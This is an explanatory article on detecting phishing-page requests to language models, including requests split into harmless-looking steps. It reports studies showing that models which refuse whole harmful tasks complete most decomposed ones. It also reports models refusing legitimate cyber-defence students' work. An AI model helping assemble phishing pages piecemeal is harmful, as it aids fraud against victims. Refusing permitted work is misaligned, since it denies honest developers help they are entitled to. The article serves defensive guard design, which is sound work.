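# Guarding language models against generating phishing pages, including requests made in parts

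## What a phishing page is and where a guard can stop one

Phishing is a form of fraud in which someone poses as a trusted organisation to obtain confidential information. The glossary entry *phishing* of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) lists eight definitions from US government publications, and several of them mention a fake website where the victim gives the information away. A phishing page is a web page of this kind, which imitates a known organisation to collect passwords, codes or card details. Fraudsters have long written these pages by hand or adapted them from phishing kits, ready-made bundles of page code. Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can now write a working web page from a description in plain language. The companies that offer these models therefore have to withhold phishing pages from fraudsters while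 still serving the many people who need an ordinary sign-in form.

### The parts of a phishing page

According to Saha Roy, Thota and colleagues (2023) in *From Chatbots to PhishBots*, a phishing page has to copy the look and behaviour of a well-known organisation's site, get the visitor to enter sensitive information, and pass that information to the attacker. A page that fails at any of these is of little use to a fraudster. Even an exact copy of a bank's front page collects nothing if it has no form, or if the form doesn't store or forward what the visitor types.

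Ji, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *PHISHGEN*, tested how often generated pages complete the whole phishing sequence. They had 14 language models produce pages imitating four brands, typed invented credentials into the forms and checked whether the server-side code had saved them. Of the 28,121 pages that displayed properly, 38.7% completed the whole sequence, compared with 57.8% of 64 phishing kits collected from real attacks. The most common fault was a form that appeared to submit normally while the server saved nothing. Results varied widely between models, with GPT-4.1 reaching 89.7%. The overall 38.7% is probably a low estimate for anyone who can program a little, because the researchers did not allow any editing of the code by hand.

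Every one of these parts also appears in honest work, so a login form is not evidence of fraud. Clients pay design agencies to reproduce their colours, fonts and logos. Shops, banks and discussion forums all ask for passwords. Any form sends what the visitor types to a server, and many legitimate sites use another company to handle sign-in or payment. Ji and colleagues found that the generated pages consist mainly of standard elements such as titles and forms. The pages' HTML, the markup that defines their structure, scored between 0.92 and 0.99 for similarity to the legitimate pages, where 1 is the closest match. GPT-5 mostly returned a generic login page that did not name a brand.

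*KnowPhish* (2024), a work on detecting phishing pages already on the web, counts a page as phishing only if it both presents itself as a particular brand, through its logo or text, and takes credentials in some way. The brand's real sign-in page also does both. A phishing page differs in who controls it and receives the data, which an investigator can often tell from the web address. A language model usually writes the code before the page has an address, so the most telling fact about a phishing page may be missing when someone asks for one.

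### Refusal and guards

A service can turn down a request in two ways. One is refusal, in which the model itself declines, as it was trained to. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes how the company's safeguards staff work with the teams that train its model, Claude, so that it learns to refuse to help with illegal activity and to recognise attempts to create fraudulent content.

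A guard is a separate program that classifies prompts, replies or pages and can block them. *GLiGuard* (2026) is a typical design. It labels text safe or unsafe, and an operator can apply it to the user's prompt before the model answers or to the reply afterwards. As a separate task, it also detects whether a reply is a refusal, and if so it labels the reply safe, whatever the user asked for.

Changing what a model refuses means training it again, which may have side effects on everything else it does. An operator can replace a guard, or run it on more of the conversation, without changing the model. A guard also typically produces a score, so the operator can choose the score at which to act and what action to take. Anthropic's classifiers can trigger extra instructions that steer the model's reply or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the reply entirely. The company also investigates patterns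 of violations and may warn a user or close the account.

Large providers use both because neither is complete. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers and later offline detection as layers of one defence. On OpenAI's own test set of attempts to talk the model out of its restrictions on cyberattacks, Astra refused 91.5% of requests, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Those requests involved a different kind of misuse from phishing pages, and Astra still did not refuse about one in twelve. A builder also cannot assume that a guard will catch whatever the model fails to refuse. In *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses*, Karne (2026) found that all seven monitors he compared caught the requests a model refused more often than the ones it answered.

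### Five places to check a request

Suppose a company runs a model on its own computers and offers it as a hosted service. A customer has spent several turns on the layout of a page for a named bank and now asks for a sign-in form to go on it. The service can check this request at five points.

A **prompt-level check** reads only the latest message. It takes little compute, runs before the model has written anything, and can stop a person who openly asks for a phishing page. Here, the latest message contains almost no evidence of phishing, because the bank's name came up several turns earlier and the remaining request is one that web developers make every day.

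A sequence-aware guard bases its decision on the prefix, which is the conversation from the first prompt through the current one. It can therefore connect the bank's name with the form even when they appear in separate requests. Saha Roy and colleagues tested their detector on individual prompts, on subsets of prompt collections, and on whole collections, which averaged about nine prompts each. Early in a conversation, the prefix of a fraudulent project may be identical to that of an honest one, and even the full conversation can't establish whether the customer really works for the bank.

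**The reply.** The code in a reply can contain details that the prompt left open, such as an organisation's name in the page title or where the form sends its data. But a single reply may contain only a style sheet or a few input fields, which are as ordinary as the prompt that produced them. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) proposes an exchange classifier, a guard that judges the model's reply together with the conversation that led to it, to identify replies that would look harmless in isolation. Its input still excludes the customer's other conversations.

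**The account's history.** A user-level guard judges an account's requests across separate conversations. Microsoft's *Abuse monitoring* describes one for the OpenAI models that Microsoft hosts. Classifiers label prompts and replies, another system scores how often and how severely a customer's use triggers them, and automated or human reviewers then confirm or correct the result. The customer may lose access. OpenAI also sets its model to refuse a broader range of cyber requests from accounts that the company considers higher risk.

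A history made up mostly of earlier alarms won't show a series of steps that raised none. Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, in *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization*, give the example of a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user might be testing an interface or running a click farm, which defrauds advertisers with false clicks. A classifier that reduces each interaction to a single number loses the pattern that would separate the two. They propose having a model summarise each interaction and then summarise the summaries. Monitoring also depends on access to the data. Microsoft lets some customers with highly confidential material opt out of human review, and concedes that detection may then be less accurate. A person who opens several accounts also splits the history among them.

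**The page at publication.** Some services host the finished site as well as writing it, so a guard there can examine the page with all its parts assembled and its web address known. Lovable, which builds websites from written descriptions, is one such service. CTech reported that the security firm Guardio would scan every site built on Lovable for phishing and impersonation as it was generated. After reports that criminals had abused the service, Lovable also described real-time checks on users' prompts and a daily scan of published projects, according to TechRadar's *Top AI website builder Lovable hit in worrying cyberattack*. Checking at publication gives a better view of the page than any of the other checks, but the service that wrote the code can't do it if the customer publishes the fake bank sign-in page on another company's server.

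### Measuring a guard

Claims about guards rest on a few measures, which are easiest to define from counts. The invented figures below describe a guard that has judged 10,000 conversations, 100 of them harmful.

| | Flagged | Passed | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Harmful | 80 | 20 | 100 |
| Harmless | 99 | 9,801 | 9,900 |
| Total | 179 | 9,821 | 10,000 |

- **Recall** is the share of harmful cases that the guard catches: 80 of 100, or 80%.
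- The **false positive rate** is the share of harmless cases that it wrongly flags: 99 of 9,900, or 1%.
- **Precision** is the share of flagged cases that are harmful: 80 of 179, or about 45%.
- The **base rate** is the share of all traffic that is harmful: 100 of 10,000, or 1%.

This guard wrongly flags only one harmless conversation in a hundred, yet most of the customers it flags have done nothing wrong. Its precision, the share of flagged conversations that are actually harmful, falls further as harmful requests become rarer. A base rate near 1% is plausible. *Improving Labeling Consistency with Detailed Constitutional Definitions and AI-Driven Evaluation* (2026) gives 0.88% for harassment in real production traffic, though the rate for phishing pages could be quite different. For its test, the study sampled 200 flagged conversations and 1,000 others per category, then reweighted the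 results to match real traffic. Without this reweighting, the measured precision would not match that of a live service.

AUC is the chance that the guard scores a random harmful case above a random harmless one, so 0.5 is random guessing and 1 is a perfect ranking. Some papers call it AUROC. It does not depend on the threshold, the score above which the guard flags a case. AUC is useful for comparing two guards, but a service has to operate at one threshold, and a high AUC does not guarantee good recall there.

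Recall should be reported with the false positive rate, because a guard that flags everything has perfect recall. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (2026) reports the two in pairs for cyberattacks. Its monitor caught 81.1% to 87.2% of attack campaigns while flagging 2.35% to 3.09% of harmless conversations, and a standard monitor caught 75.0% while flagging 2.72%. Recall is measured here over campaigns, and the false positive rate over conversations. The choice of unit also matters for phishing pages, because a guard that flags only the last of nine prompts counts as catching the conversation even though the customer already has eight answers.

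### Steps in one conversation, steps in several

A decomposed request splits a harmful task into steps that each look harmless alone. In 2023, Saha Roy and colleagues found that chatbots refused an explicit request for a phishing page but supplied its components. The models they tested are long out of date, but the problem isn't specific to them, because the components are ordinary web development.

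If the customer asks for all the steps in one conversation, a guard can read them together, because the model normally needs the earlier turns to answer the current one. The remaining task is to teach the guard which combinations of ordinary requests point to a phishing page.

Steps spread over several conversations are harder to catch, since no single prefix contains the whole task. *Benchmarking Misuse Mitigation Against Covert Adversaries* (2025) points out that standard monitors treat conversations in isolation, and argues for detection across separate user contexts. To do this, a provider has to store requests and decide which belong together, which reduces privacy and risks linking innocent requests. Not doing it is worse, because when a customer collects the parts in separate conversations, joins them at home and publishes the page elsewhere, the account's history is the only one of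 the five checks in which the parts appear together. A customer who uses a different account for each part avoids that check too.

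## Why refusing single prompts misses a request made in parts

A prompt-level check evaluates each request in a project without considering the others. But a phishing page does its harm as a whole, and whether the answers combine into one depends on all the requests together.

Checking each prompt more accurately doesn't stop a request made in parts. *LLM Censorship* (2023) gave an early explanation of these "mosaic prompts", in which a user who knows the structure of a forbidden text asks for permitted pieces and fits them into it. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) proves a stronger result for computer programs. Even a monitor that can tell without error whether any single request amounts to a dangerous program will correctly allow requests for the pieces, because no piece is that program. Phishing pages fit the proof well because the plan of a sign-in page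 is common knowledge, and a fraudster can join the parts on a private computer where no monitor runs.

### The likelihood ratio of a single step

A service could reply that it doesn't need to find harm in the request itself. It could treat the request as a clue to who is asking. The strength of such a clue is its likelihood ratio, which compares how often phishers and honest users send the same prompt:

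L(x) = P(x | phisher) / P(x | honest user)

If a prompt makes up the same share of phishers' requests as of honest users' requests, L(x) is 1 and the prompt carries no information about the sender. If this holds for every step of a decomposed request, the check flags the same share of both groups' steps, whichever prompts it flags. Its recall then equals its false positive rate, and its AUC is 0.5. A threshold that passes 99% of honest users' steps also passes 99% of phishers' steps. A larger or better-trained classifier would score the same, because the prompt doesn't contain information about which group the sender belongs to.

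*Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* (Sun, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) makes the same argument using "matched controls", honest requests for exactly the functions that an attack needs. The attacker later combines the answer with others to complete a harmful task, and the honest user does not. That difference arises after the service has replied, so a check that blocks one request based on its content must also block the other.

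A filter for video requests came close to this limit in practice. According to *Budgeted Safety Verification for Streaming Video Generation* (2026), the filter blocked 97.9% of a benchmark's unsafe requests. It blocked 21.8% of 509 requests whose writers had an unsafe intention but never named the harm, and 20.8% of 130 plainly benign requests in risky subject areas. The ratio of the last two rates gives a likelihood ratio of about 1.05 for a block, which suggests that the filter was responding to the subject and hardly at all to the intention. The ratio is rough because the benign group was small, and results for video may not carry over to web development. Still, the same pattern would be unsurprising for sign-in forms, where an honest request and a fraudulent one can have identical wording.

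Most steps probably give only a weak clue that the user is phishing. For example, a phisher may be somewhat more likely than other users to ask for a page in a bank's colours. If phishers are at most three times as likely as honest users to send any given prompt, then a check's recall on single prompts can't exceed three times its false positive rate. A check that wrongly flags 1% of honest requests would therefore catch at most 3% of phishers' requests. Over five independent requests, it would flag at most 14% of phishers at least once, along with about 5% of honest users.

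### Adding up weak evidence

The same weak clues are much stronger evidence when combined. Bayes' rule combines them by multiplying the odds that a user is a phisher before any request arrives by the likelihood ratio of each step. In the invented example below, one user in a thousand is a phisher, so the prior odds are 1:999. A phisher is three times as likely as another user to take each of the five steps, and the steps are independent within each group.

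| Steps taken into account | Odds of phisher to honest user | Chance that the user is a phisher |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 1:999 | 0.1% |
| 1 | 3:999 | 0.3% |
| 2 | 9:999 | 0.9% |
| 3 | 27:999 | 2.6% |
| 4 | 81:999 | 7.5% |
| 5 | 243:999 | 19.6% |

A prompt-level check judges each of the five prompts separately, so each time it has only the information in the second row. That information never justifies putting the chance of phishing above 0.3%, while a sequence-aware guard that reads all five steps can put it at about 20%.

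At a 20% chance, four in five of the users who look like this are still honest. That is too many to cut off without a further check, but a 20% chance would justify a closer look by a slower classifier or a human reviewer. The result also depends heavily on how common phishers are among all users. The same five steps would raise the chance to 71% if one user in a hundred were a phisher, but to only 2.4% if one in ten thousand were.

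The weak part of this calculation is the assumption that the steps are independent. Anyone who builds a sign-in page, honest or not, tends to ask for a password field, a button and an error message. Once the first of these has appeared, the other two give the guard very little new evidence, so multiplying the three ratios counts almost the same evidence three times. In the extreme case, where each later step follows automatically from the first, all five steps provide no more evidence than the first alone, and the chance stays at 0.3%.

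### Combinations that say more than their parts

Dependence between features can also help the guard. Suppose a well-known brand name, a password field, and a form that sends its data to an outside destination each appear in 90% of phishing projects and 30% of honest ones, giving each a likelihood ratio of 3. If the features were independent, all three would appear together in 72.9% of phishing projects and 2.7% of honest ones, a ratio of 27.

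Honest projects probably don't combine these features so freely. People who mention a famous brand are often writing a review or a marketing page, which needs no password, while those who need a password field are mostly building a site under their own name. If only 0.3% of honest projects had all three features, the ratio would be 243, and the three together would be as strong evidence as the five independent steps in the table. Even a feature with a ratio of 1 by itself may become informative when combined with another.

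A guard that scores each prompt separately and adds up the scores can't use this extra evidence. Each score is usually the logarithm of a likelihood ratio, so adding the scores is equivalent to multiplying the ratios. In the example, such a guard would get 27 and miss the rest. To find the extra evidence, the guard has to consider the brand, the password field and the destination together.

*Reflections and Fragments* (2026) gives a formal condition for a guard's memory. The guard may compress the history of a conversation, but it must never assign the same state to two histories if an answer can lead to harm after one but not the other. A prompt-level check cannot meet this condition because it keeps no history. A running total fails it whenever a dangerous combination and a set of unrelated mild clues add up to the same number.

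Besides good memory, the work requires that wherever an honest user needs a real answer, giving it can't lead to harm. Web development often doesn't meet this requirement. A design agency working for a bank may have the same entire conversation with the model as a fraudster, and then no guard can tell them apart by reading it.

### Refusal of whole and divided tasks

If the argument is right, models will refuse a harmful task as a whole but help with most of its steps. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested this with DecompBench, a set of 253 harmful tasks for agents, which are language models that can operate software. The tasks ranged from stealing data to falsifying audit records. The agents worked in a simulated company with databases, code repositories, file storage and a messaging system, and a typical task involved two or three of these services.

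The researchers gave each of seven models every task both as a single prompt and as a series of steps, six on average. They cleared the conversation history after each step but kept changes to files and databases, so the model could continue the work without the earlier instructions. This is similar to a customer making each request in a new conversation or from a new account.

| Model | Whole tasks refused | Divided tasks refused |
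|---|---:|---:|
| Claude Opus 5 | 96.4% | 14.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.7% | 16.6% |
| GPT-5 | 92.9% | 9.1% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.4% | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3 | 89.7% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 88.3% | 5.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-30B | 23.8% | 1.8% |

Six of the models refused 88.3% to 96.4% of tasks given whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% of tasks divided into steps. The second range makes refusal look more common than it was, because a task counted as refused if the model refused any one step. If refusals were independent and equally likely at each of six steps, the models would have refused only about 1% to 3% of steps. The same models fully completed at most 2.8% of the tasks given whole, compared with 42.7% to 68.3% of the divided ones.

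The two newest closed models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, refused more of the divided tasks than the other models did, so models may be improving somewhat from one generation to the next. They still refused no step in about five in six tasks. When a divided task failed, the cause was usually an error such as a malformed command, and refusals accounted for at most 32.1% of any model's failures.

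Kothamasu and colleagues also gave the 1,522 steps, one at a time, to three guard models: Llama Guard 4, Qwen3Guard and Granite Guardian. On average, these labelled 97.3%, 96.5% and 97.0% of the steps benign. A human annotator who checked 150 of the steps agreed with the guards on at least 94.7% of them. This is weaker evidence against guards than it looks, because the researchers designed every step to be harmless in isolation and used the guards to confirm that it was. They also didn't compare the steps with honest requests for the same operations. If a guard flags 3% of the attack steps, a flag is informative only if the guard flags fewer than 3% of similar honest steps, which the test didn't measure. However, other results also suggest that guards miss divided requests, including an AUC close to chance for Llama Guard.

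It is uncertain how far these figures apply to phishing pages. Only 6 of the 101 hand-written templates behind the tasks fall under social engineering, a category that covers disinformation and framing colleagues as well as internal phishing campaigns. The benchmark also used a single automated method to divide tasks, and a different method could produce higher or lower refusal rates. The gap could well be wider for phishing pages, because some of DecompBench's steps involve audit logs or account permissions, which might make a cautious model more likely to refuse, whereas a style sheet or an input field gives it no reason to.

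### How often models refuse a direct request

Models have not always reliably refused even openly harmful requests, where refusal works best. In August 2024, Çetin, Birinci and colleagues sent seven direct requests for phishing pages to six systems, ten times each (*Exploring the Cybercrime Potential of LLMs*). The systems were the web and API versions of GPT-4o and Gemini, plus Llama 3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B. They fulfilled 317 of the 420 requests (about 75%), with rates from 61% for Gemini's API to 93% for Mixtral.

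The models did not always supply a usable page when they fulfilled a request. Reviewers rated 152 of the 317 results as high quality, meaning nearly ready to use, and only 31 included server code, though the prompts had not specifically asked for it. Some of the direct prompts also claimed a training or research purpose, or asked for an imitation of a brand, so the 75% figure covers both blunt requests and slightly softened ones. All these models are now old, so the result mainly shows how little protection refusal offered two years ago.

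Later studies show large differences between models. Mishra, Varshney and Sahithi (2026), in *GuardPhish*, ran eight open models without an outside guard and gave each 200 prompts for web phishing, some explicit and some framed as legitimate work. Llama 3.1 8B gave a substantive answer to 5% of them and Phi-3 14B to 99.5%. The share of prompts that produced directly usable phishing material ranged from 2.5% for Llama to 84% for Vicuna 13B.

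Five of the eight models had also classified prompts when the collection was built, so their ability to recognise phishing can be compared with their refusal to write it. Phi-3 missed only 0.8% of the phishing prompts when labelling them, but answered nearly all of the web-phishing prompts when asked to reply. The labels came mostly from a majority vote that included Phi-3, so the 0.8% somewhat understates its miss rate, but this is far too small an effect to explain the gap. An operator who tests whether a model can identify phishing therefore learns very little about what it will refuse to write.

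The closest figures for commercial models come from somewhat different requests. Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, asked six models for phishing emails aimed at older people, using ten prompts in each of four categories, one of which was the plain request. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 were the least likely to help. Each of the other four complied with at least 70% of the prompts in one or more categories.

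Ji and colleagues did test pages, but with reworded requests that left out the word "phishing". GPT-5 returned nothing for 12% of requests to imitate Facebook, 16% for Amazon, 22% for PayPal and 24% for the bank Wells Fargo. Only 2.7% to 22.9% of the pages it did produce named the brand, so counting refusals alone would miss the caution it showed by making the other pages generic.

None of these figures shows how often a 2026 commercial model refuses a plain request for a phishing page. The best available indication that this rate is now high comes from DecompBench, where GPT-5.6 Sol refused 93.7% of whole tasks and Claude Opus 5 refused 96.4%.

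### What refusal still achieves

Refusing most direct requests is useful even though a fraudster can split the request into parts. It stops people who ask openly and don't persist. The rest must know which parts a page needs, get each one, and make them work together. Someone who can't program may fail at that last step, since many of the complete pages in the study by Ji and colleagues appeared to accept a password but saved nothing.

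Refusal may also push a fraudster towards a worse model. Ji and colleagues tested four "uncensored" models, whose makers had removed their restrictions. These answered at least 98.3% of requests, with or without the word "phishing", but the share of their pages that worked from form to saved password rarely exceeded 45.4%, about half of GPT-4.1's rate. In DecompBench, a small Llama model with its refusal training removed refused none of the whole tasks but completed none of them either. A phishing page is much easier than those tasks, so refusal by the best models delays a determined fraudster and lowers the quality of the result, but doesn't prevent them from getting a working page.

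Forcing someone to request a phishing page in five parts also helps the other guards, because it gives them five prompts to judge instead of one. If the prompts are in one conversation, a sequence-aware guard can combine them as in the table of odds.

Where a model's own training is too weak to make it refuse phishing prompts, a guard that checks each prompt can block them. Mishra and colleagues trained small classifiers on their collection of prompts, and the best one labelled 98.27% of held-out prompts correctly. Half of those prompts were phishing and all came from the same collection, so accuracy in live traffic would probably be lower. Saha Roy and colleagues had earlier trained a classifier on phishing prompts for a similar purpose.

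### Whether stricter refusal would be enough

A provider might respond by training its model to refuse more. This could help because a decomposed request fails if the fraudster can't get one of the necessary parts, so the model doesn't have to recognise the whole plan. Sun and colleagues point out that even a defence that can't tell attack steps from honest ones will disrupt some attacks by blocking both.

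Refusing individual steps also blocks honest developers. Suppose a model refuses 10% of ordinary web-development steps at random. It interrupts 41% of five-step projects, whether phishing or honest. If each user repeats a refused request once, and the second decision is independent of the first, the figure falls to about 5% for both groups. Consistent refusal would prevent this, but it would also deny the refused part to every honest developer who needs it. Even if the model refuses only steps that phishers are three times as likely as honest developers to request, at prior odds of 1:999 it turns away 333 honest requests for each fraudulent one.

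GuardPhish gives a rough idea of how many false alarms a strict rule causes. Its five labelling models were instructed to class a prompt as phishing whenever the intent was uncertain. They wrongly flagged between 5.4% and 26.0% of the harmless prompts, largely those about recognising or preventing phishing. The researchers had chosen harmless prompts that resembled the phishing ones, so ordinary traffic should produce fewer false alarms. But even at a rate of 5.4%, if one prompt in a thousand were phishing, the model would flag about 54 harmless prompts for each phishing prompt it caught.

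The best evidence on real users comes from computer security. In *Defensive Refusal Bias*, Campbell, Kale and colleagues (2026) examined 2,390 prompts from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student teams protect live systems against professional attackers. Every request was legitimate, but the three models tested refused 12.2% of them. They refused 30.5% of prompts containing words associated with attacks, such as "exploit" or "payload", and 11.2% of prompts without such words. They refused most often, 43.8% of the time, when the request was about system hardening, which means closing weaknesses before an attacker can use them.

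Requests from students who said they had authorisation were refused 21.8% of the time, against 11.6% for other students. When the researchers removed the statement and kept the task, the rate fell to 13.7%, so the statement itself seems to have been part of the cause. A model has good reason to give such a claim little weight, since a fraudster can make it just as easily. But treating it as a sign of guilt makes sense only if fraudsters make the claim more often than honest users do, and prompts collected only from defenders can't show whether they do.

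These figures need some care because the three models date from 2024 and the refusal count includes vague or evasive answers, which a text-matching program identified. Students defending a network also use more alarming language than someone building a shop's sign-in page, who today probably meets few refusals. A stricter rule on sign-in forms or company colours would lead models to refuse ordinary web developers more often, as they did these students, whose legitimate work resembles an attack.

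Stricter refusal is justified for prompts that are strong evidence of fraud by themselves. Fraudsters are far more likely than honest users to ask for a copy of a named bank's sign-in page that sends the passwords to a private address, and refusing such a request does little harm to honest users. It would mostly affect security trainers who run practice phishing campaigns, and a provider could verify them and give them separate access. GPT-5's tendency to supply a generic page is a milder version of the same policy, although a fraudster can add the bank's name and logo by hand.

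Refusing the separate parts would burden honest developers too much for too little protection. Campbell and colleagues recommend that models consider more of the conversation when judging a user's intent. A model or guard that does this can wait to refuse until the brand, the password field and the destination have appeared together, so it doesn't block the many developers who ask for only one of them.

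## Training a classifier that reads the conversation as it grows

A guard that acts only when a brand, a password field and a destination have appeared together must learn from labelled examples which combinations matter. Saha Roy and colleagues trained such a guard in 2023 and published the final version at the 2024 IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy. Their guard is a small language model trained on a few thousand labelled prompts. The chatbots in their study are obsolete, but a builder could follow the same steps today. The paper also gives enough detail to show where the method is likely to fail.

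### Collecting the conversations

The researchers had language models write both the phishing and the legitimate conversations. GPT-3.5 produced 117 sets of prompts for phishing pages and GPT-4 produced 141, for a total of 258 sets with about nine prompts each. Each set contains only the user's side of one conversation. The sets covered eight types of page, of which one was an ordinary fake sign-in page and the other seven had an added deceptive feature. The same two models wrote 258 legitimate conversations, containing 1,986 prompts in all.

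The researchers assigned each conversation a brand, drawn at random from a list of the organisations that phishers imitate most. The legitimate conversations name these brands too, so the classifier can't score well by treating every mention of a famous company as fraud. Anyone who collects new training data should take the same precaution. They then removed numbering and labels such as "step 1" from the prompts, and recorded which conversation each prompt came from and its position in that conversation.

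### Labelling the prompts

To decide which prompts counted as phishing, one researcher read 40 prompts from each of the eight page types and drew up a codebook, a list of themes with a label, a description and examples for each. Themes such as sending data elsewhere and randomising web addresses counted as phishing, while choosing fonts counted as benign. Two researchers then labelled the prompts with this codebook, adding six themes to the original 29 as they settled their disagreements.

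They measured how well they had agreed on the first pass with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Here p_o is the share of prompts that both people labeled the same way, and p_e is the share on which they would agree if each assigned labels at random, in the same proportions as they actually used. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

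The two researchers reached a kappa of 0.71. If each of them labelled about 52% of the prompts as phishing, which is the share in the final data, they would agree on about 50% of prompts by chance, and a kappa of 0.71 would mean that they actually agreed on about 86%. That is respectable for a judgement of this kind. The finished classifier matched the final labels on 94% of single prompts, probably more often than the two researchers first matched each other, so part of its accuracy comes from learning how this pair settled their doubtful cases.

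The 258 phishing conversations contained 1,255 prompts with a final label of phishing and 1,137 with a final label of benign. Almost half of the requests thus looked like ordinary web development, even to people who knew what the project was for. The researchers labelled every prompt in the legitimate conversations benign.

Later projects have replaced most of the human labelling. Mishra and colleagues had five language models label each prompt and reported a kappa of 0.91, using a version for more than two labellers. (Their figure for chance agreement, 0.479, is impossible because the minimum with two labels is 0.5, but correcting it barely changes kappa.) This agreement doesn't show that the labels are right, because all five models followed the same instructions, including the rule to label a prompt phishing when in doubt, and could easily make the same mistakes.

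Another approach is to label a prompt by what it produces. *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) describes a collection of 1,559 ordinary-looking developer prompts that led models to write code containing the addresses of scam sites. The labels came from automated lists of malicious addresses, so the method needs no human judgement. But these labels don't suit a guard that may cut off a customer, because the person who typed such a prompt may be the victim of a bad reply rather than an attacker.

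### Brand owners and phishing training

A bank's developers, and security staff preparing phishing training, may write the same prompts as a fraudster, so labellers need a rule for these prompts.

The codebook covered one such case with a rule about logos. A prompt was phishing if it asked for the brand's logo at the top of the page, as on a real login page, and benign if it mentioned a logo without saying where to put it. Two labellers can apply this rule consistently, but a bank's developers also put the logo at the top. The rule separates detailed requests from vague ones, and either a fraudster or an employee can write both kinds.

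The instructions that Mishra and colleagues gave their labelling models have a similar gap. Under these instructions, standard login forms for lawful applications and a company's verification messages for its own service are benign, provided that the prompt doesn't involve impersonating a real brand. A developer who works for the brand isn't impersonating it, but the prompt can't prove that. The instructions also class "simulating" malicious activity as phishing, so a model that follows them will label an authorised training exercise as phishing.

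If labellers guess at each customer's honesty, nearly identical conversations will get opposite labels. The classifier then learns nothing useful from them, or it learns an incidental cue such as the words "for our company", which anyone can type. Mishra and colleagues removed notes about educational purposes that the language model had added to its prompts, because the notes would have pushed a classifier towards the benign label. This was sensible, but real customers state their purposes, and a classifier trained without such statements may react to them unpredictably.

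A better solution is to have the text label describe only the page. A conversation that would produce a copy of a named bank's sign-in page gets the same label whoever wrote it. The service records separately whether it has verified the customer, using evidence from outside the conversation, such as proof that the customer controls the bank's web domain or a contract for phishing training. The classifier identifies what the customer is building, and the service decides who may have it. Verified customers get the page, and others get a generic version or wait for a review. This will annoy small agencies that have a real client and no quick way to prove it, a problem that no labelling scheme could avoid.

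### Choosing the classifier

Saha Roy and colleagues trained their classifier on single prompts. They used 70% of the 1,255 phishing prompts and 1,534 benign prompts, which came from both kinds of conversation, for training and the other 30%, about 837 prompts, for testing. They compared six small language models that had already learned general English from large amounts of text, and fine-tuned each one (continued its training on labelled examples) to classify phishing prompts. Each model went through the training prompts ten times and could read at most 512 tokens (words or parts of words) at once.

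The table gives each model's F1, which is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, and its median time to judge one prompt.

| Model | F1 | Seconds per prompt |
|---|---:|---:|
| RoBERTa | 0.94 | 0.82 |
| BERT | 0.94 | 0.86 |
| ELECTRA | 0.93 | 0.17 |
| DistilBERT | 0.93 | 0.43 |
| XLNet | 0.93 | 1.21 |
| DeBERTa | 0.93 | 1.40 |

The researchers chose RoBERTa for its balance of performance and speed, but on these figures ELECTRA looks like the better choice. A difference of 0.01 corresponds to roughly eight of the 837 test prompts, and a different random split could easily reverse it. ELECTRA was almost five times as fast, and speed matters more for a guard that runs again at every prompt. Over a conversation of nine prompts, RoBERTa would add more than seven seconds of delay and ELECTRA about a second and a half. Current hardware would shorten both times but would probably change the ratio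 between them less.

Newer results also favour small models. DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, was the most accurate of the five classifiers that Mishra and colleagues trained. It beat RoBERTa by 0.7 percentage points on a test set of about 14,000 prompts, which is large enough that the gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

Saha Roy and colleagues released their classifier as *ScamLLM*. Its model card describes a classifier for both website and email prompts, but the results below come only from website prompts. A builder who downloads it should test it rather than assume the published accuracy applies.

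### Single prompts, whole conversations and prefixes

The researchers tested a classifier in three ways. In the first, it judged single prompts. In the second, it judged whole conversations, with all the prompts joined into one text. In the third, it judged prefixes of the conversation, meaning the first prompt, then the first two together, and so on to the end.

| Trained on | Tested on | Test cases | Accuracy |
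|---|---|---:|---:|
| Single prompts | Single prompts | about 837 | 0.94 |
| Single prompts | Whole conversations | 155 | 0.92 or 0.93 |
| Whole conversations | Whole conversations | 155 | 0.92 or 0.93 |
| Single prompts | Prefixes | 1,232 | 0.96 |

A check on single prompts can act before the model answers, but it can't see the rest of the conversation. Judging the whole conversation provides that context too late, because a service knows that a conversation is complete only when the customer stops typing, and by then the customer has every answer. Reviewing finished conversations still helps a service decide whether to close an account.

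In a live service, a guard has only the conversation so far, or prefix, so of the three tests only the prefix test measures a guard that can use context and still act in time.

### The prefix loop

To use the classifier this way, the service runs it on the growing text each time a prompt arrives:

```
history = empty text

for each new prompt:
    prefix = history + prompt
    score  = classifier(prefix)

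    if score >= threshold:
        do not pass the prompt to the model
        send the conversation for review
        stop
    otherwise:
        let the model answer
        history = prefix
```

In the study, the classifier output yes or no, and the loop ended at the first yes. The score and threshold here do the same job but let the operator choose how cautious to be.

The next table follows the loop through a conversation of five requests. The scores are invented and the threshold is 0.80.

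| Step | Subject of the request | Score alone | Score of prefix | Result |
|---:|---|---:|---:|---|
| 1 | Layout in the style of a named bank | 0.10 | 0.10 | Answered |
| 2 | Fields for a user name and password | 0.05 | 0.35 | Answered |
| 3 | The bank's logo | 0.12 | 0.62 | Answered |
| 4 | Where the form sends its data | 0.20 | 0.91 | Withheld |
| 5 | Message after signing in | 0.04 | – | Not reached |

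A prompt-level check with the same threshold would allow all five requests, since none scores above 0.20 alone. The loop stops at the fourth request, before the model writes the code that sends the data, though the customer still keeps the first three answers. A threshold of 0.60 would have stopped the conversation one step earlier, but it would also interrupt more developers who were adding a logo to their own employer's form.

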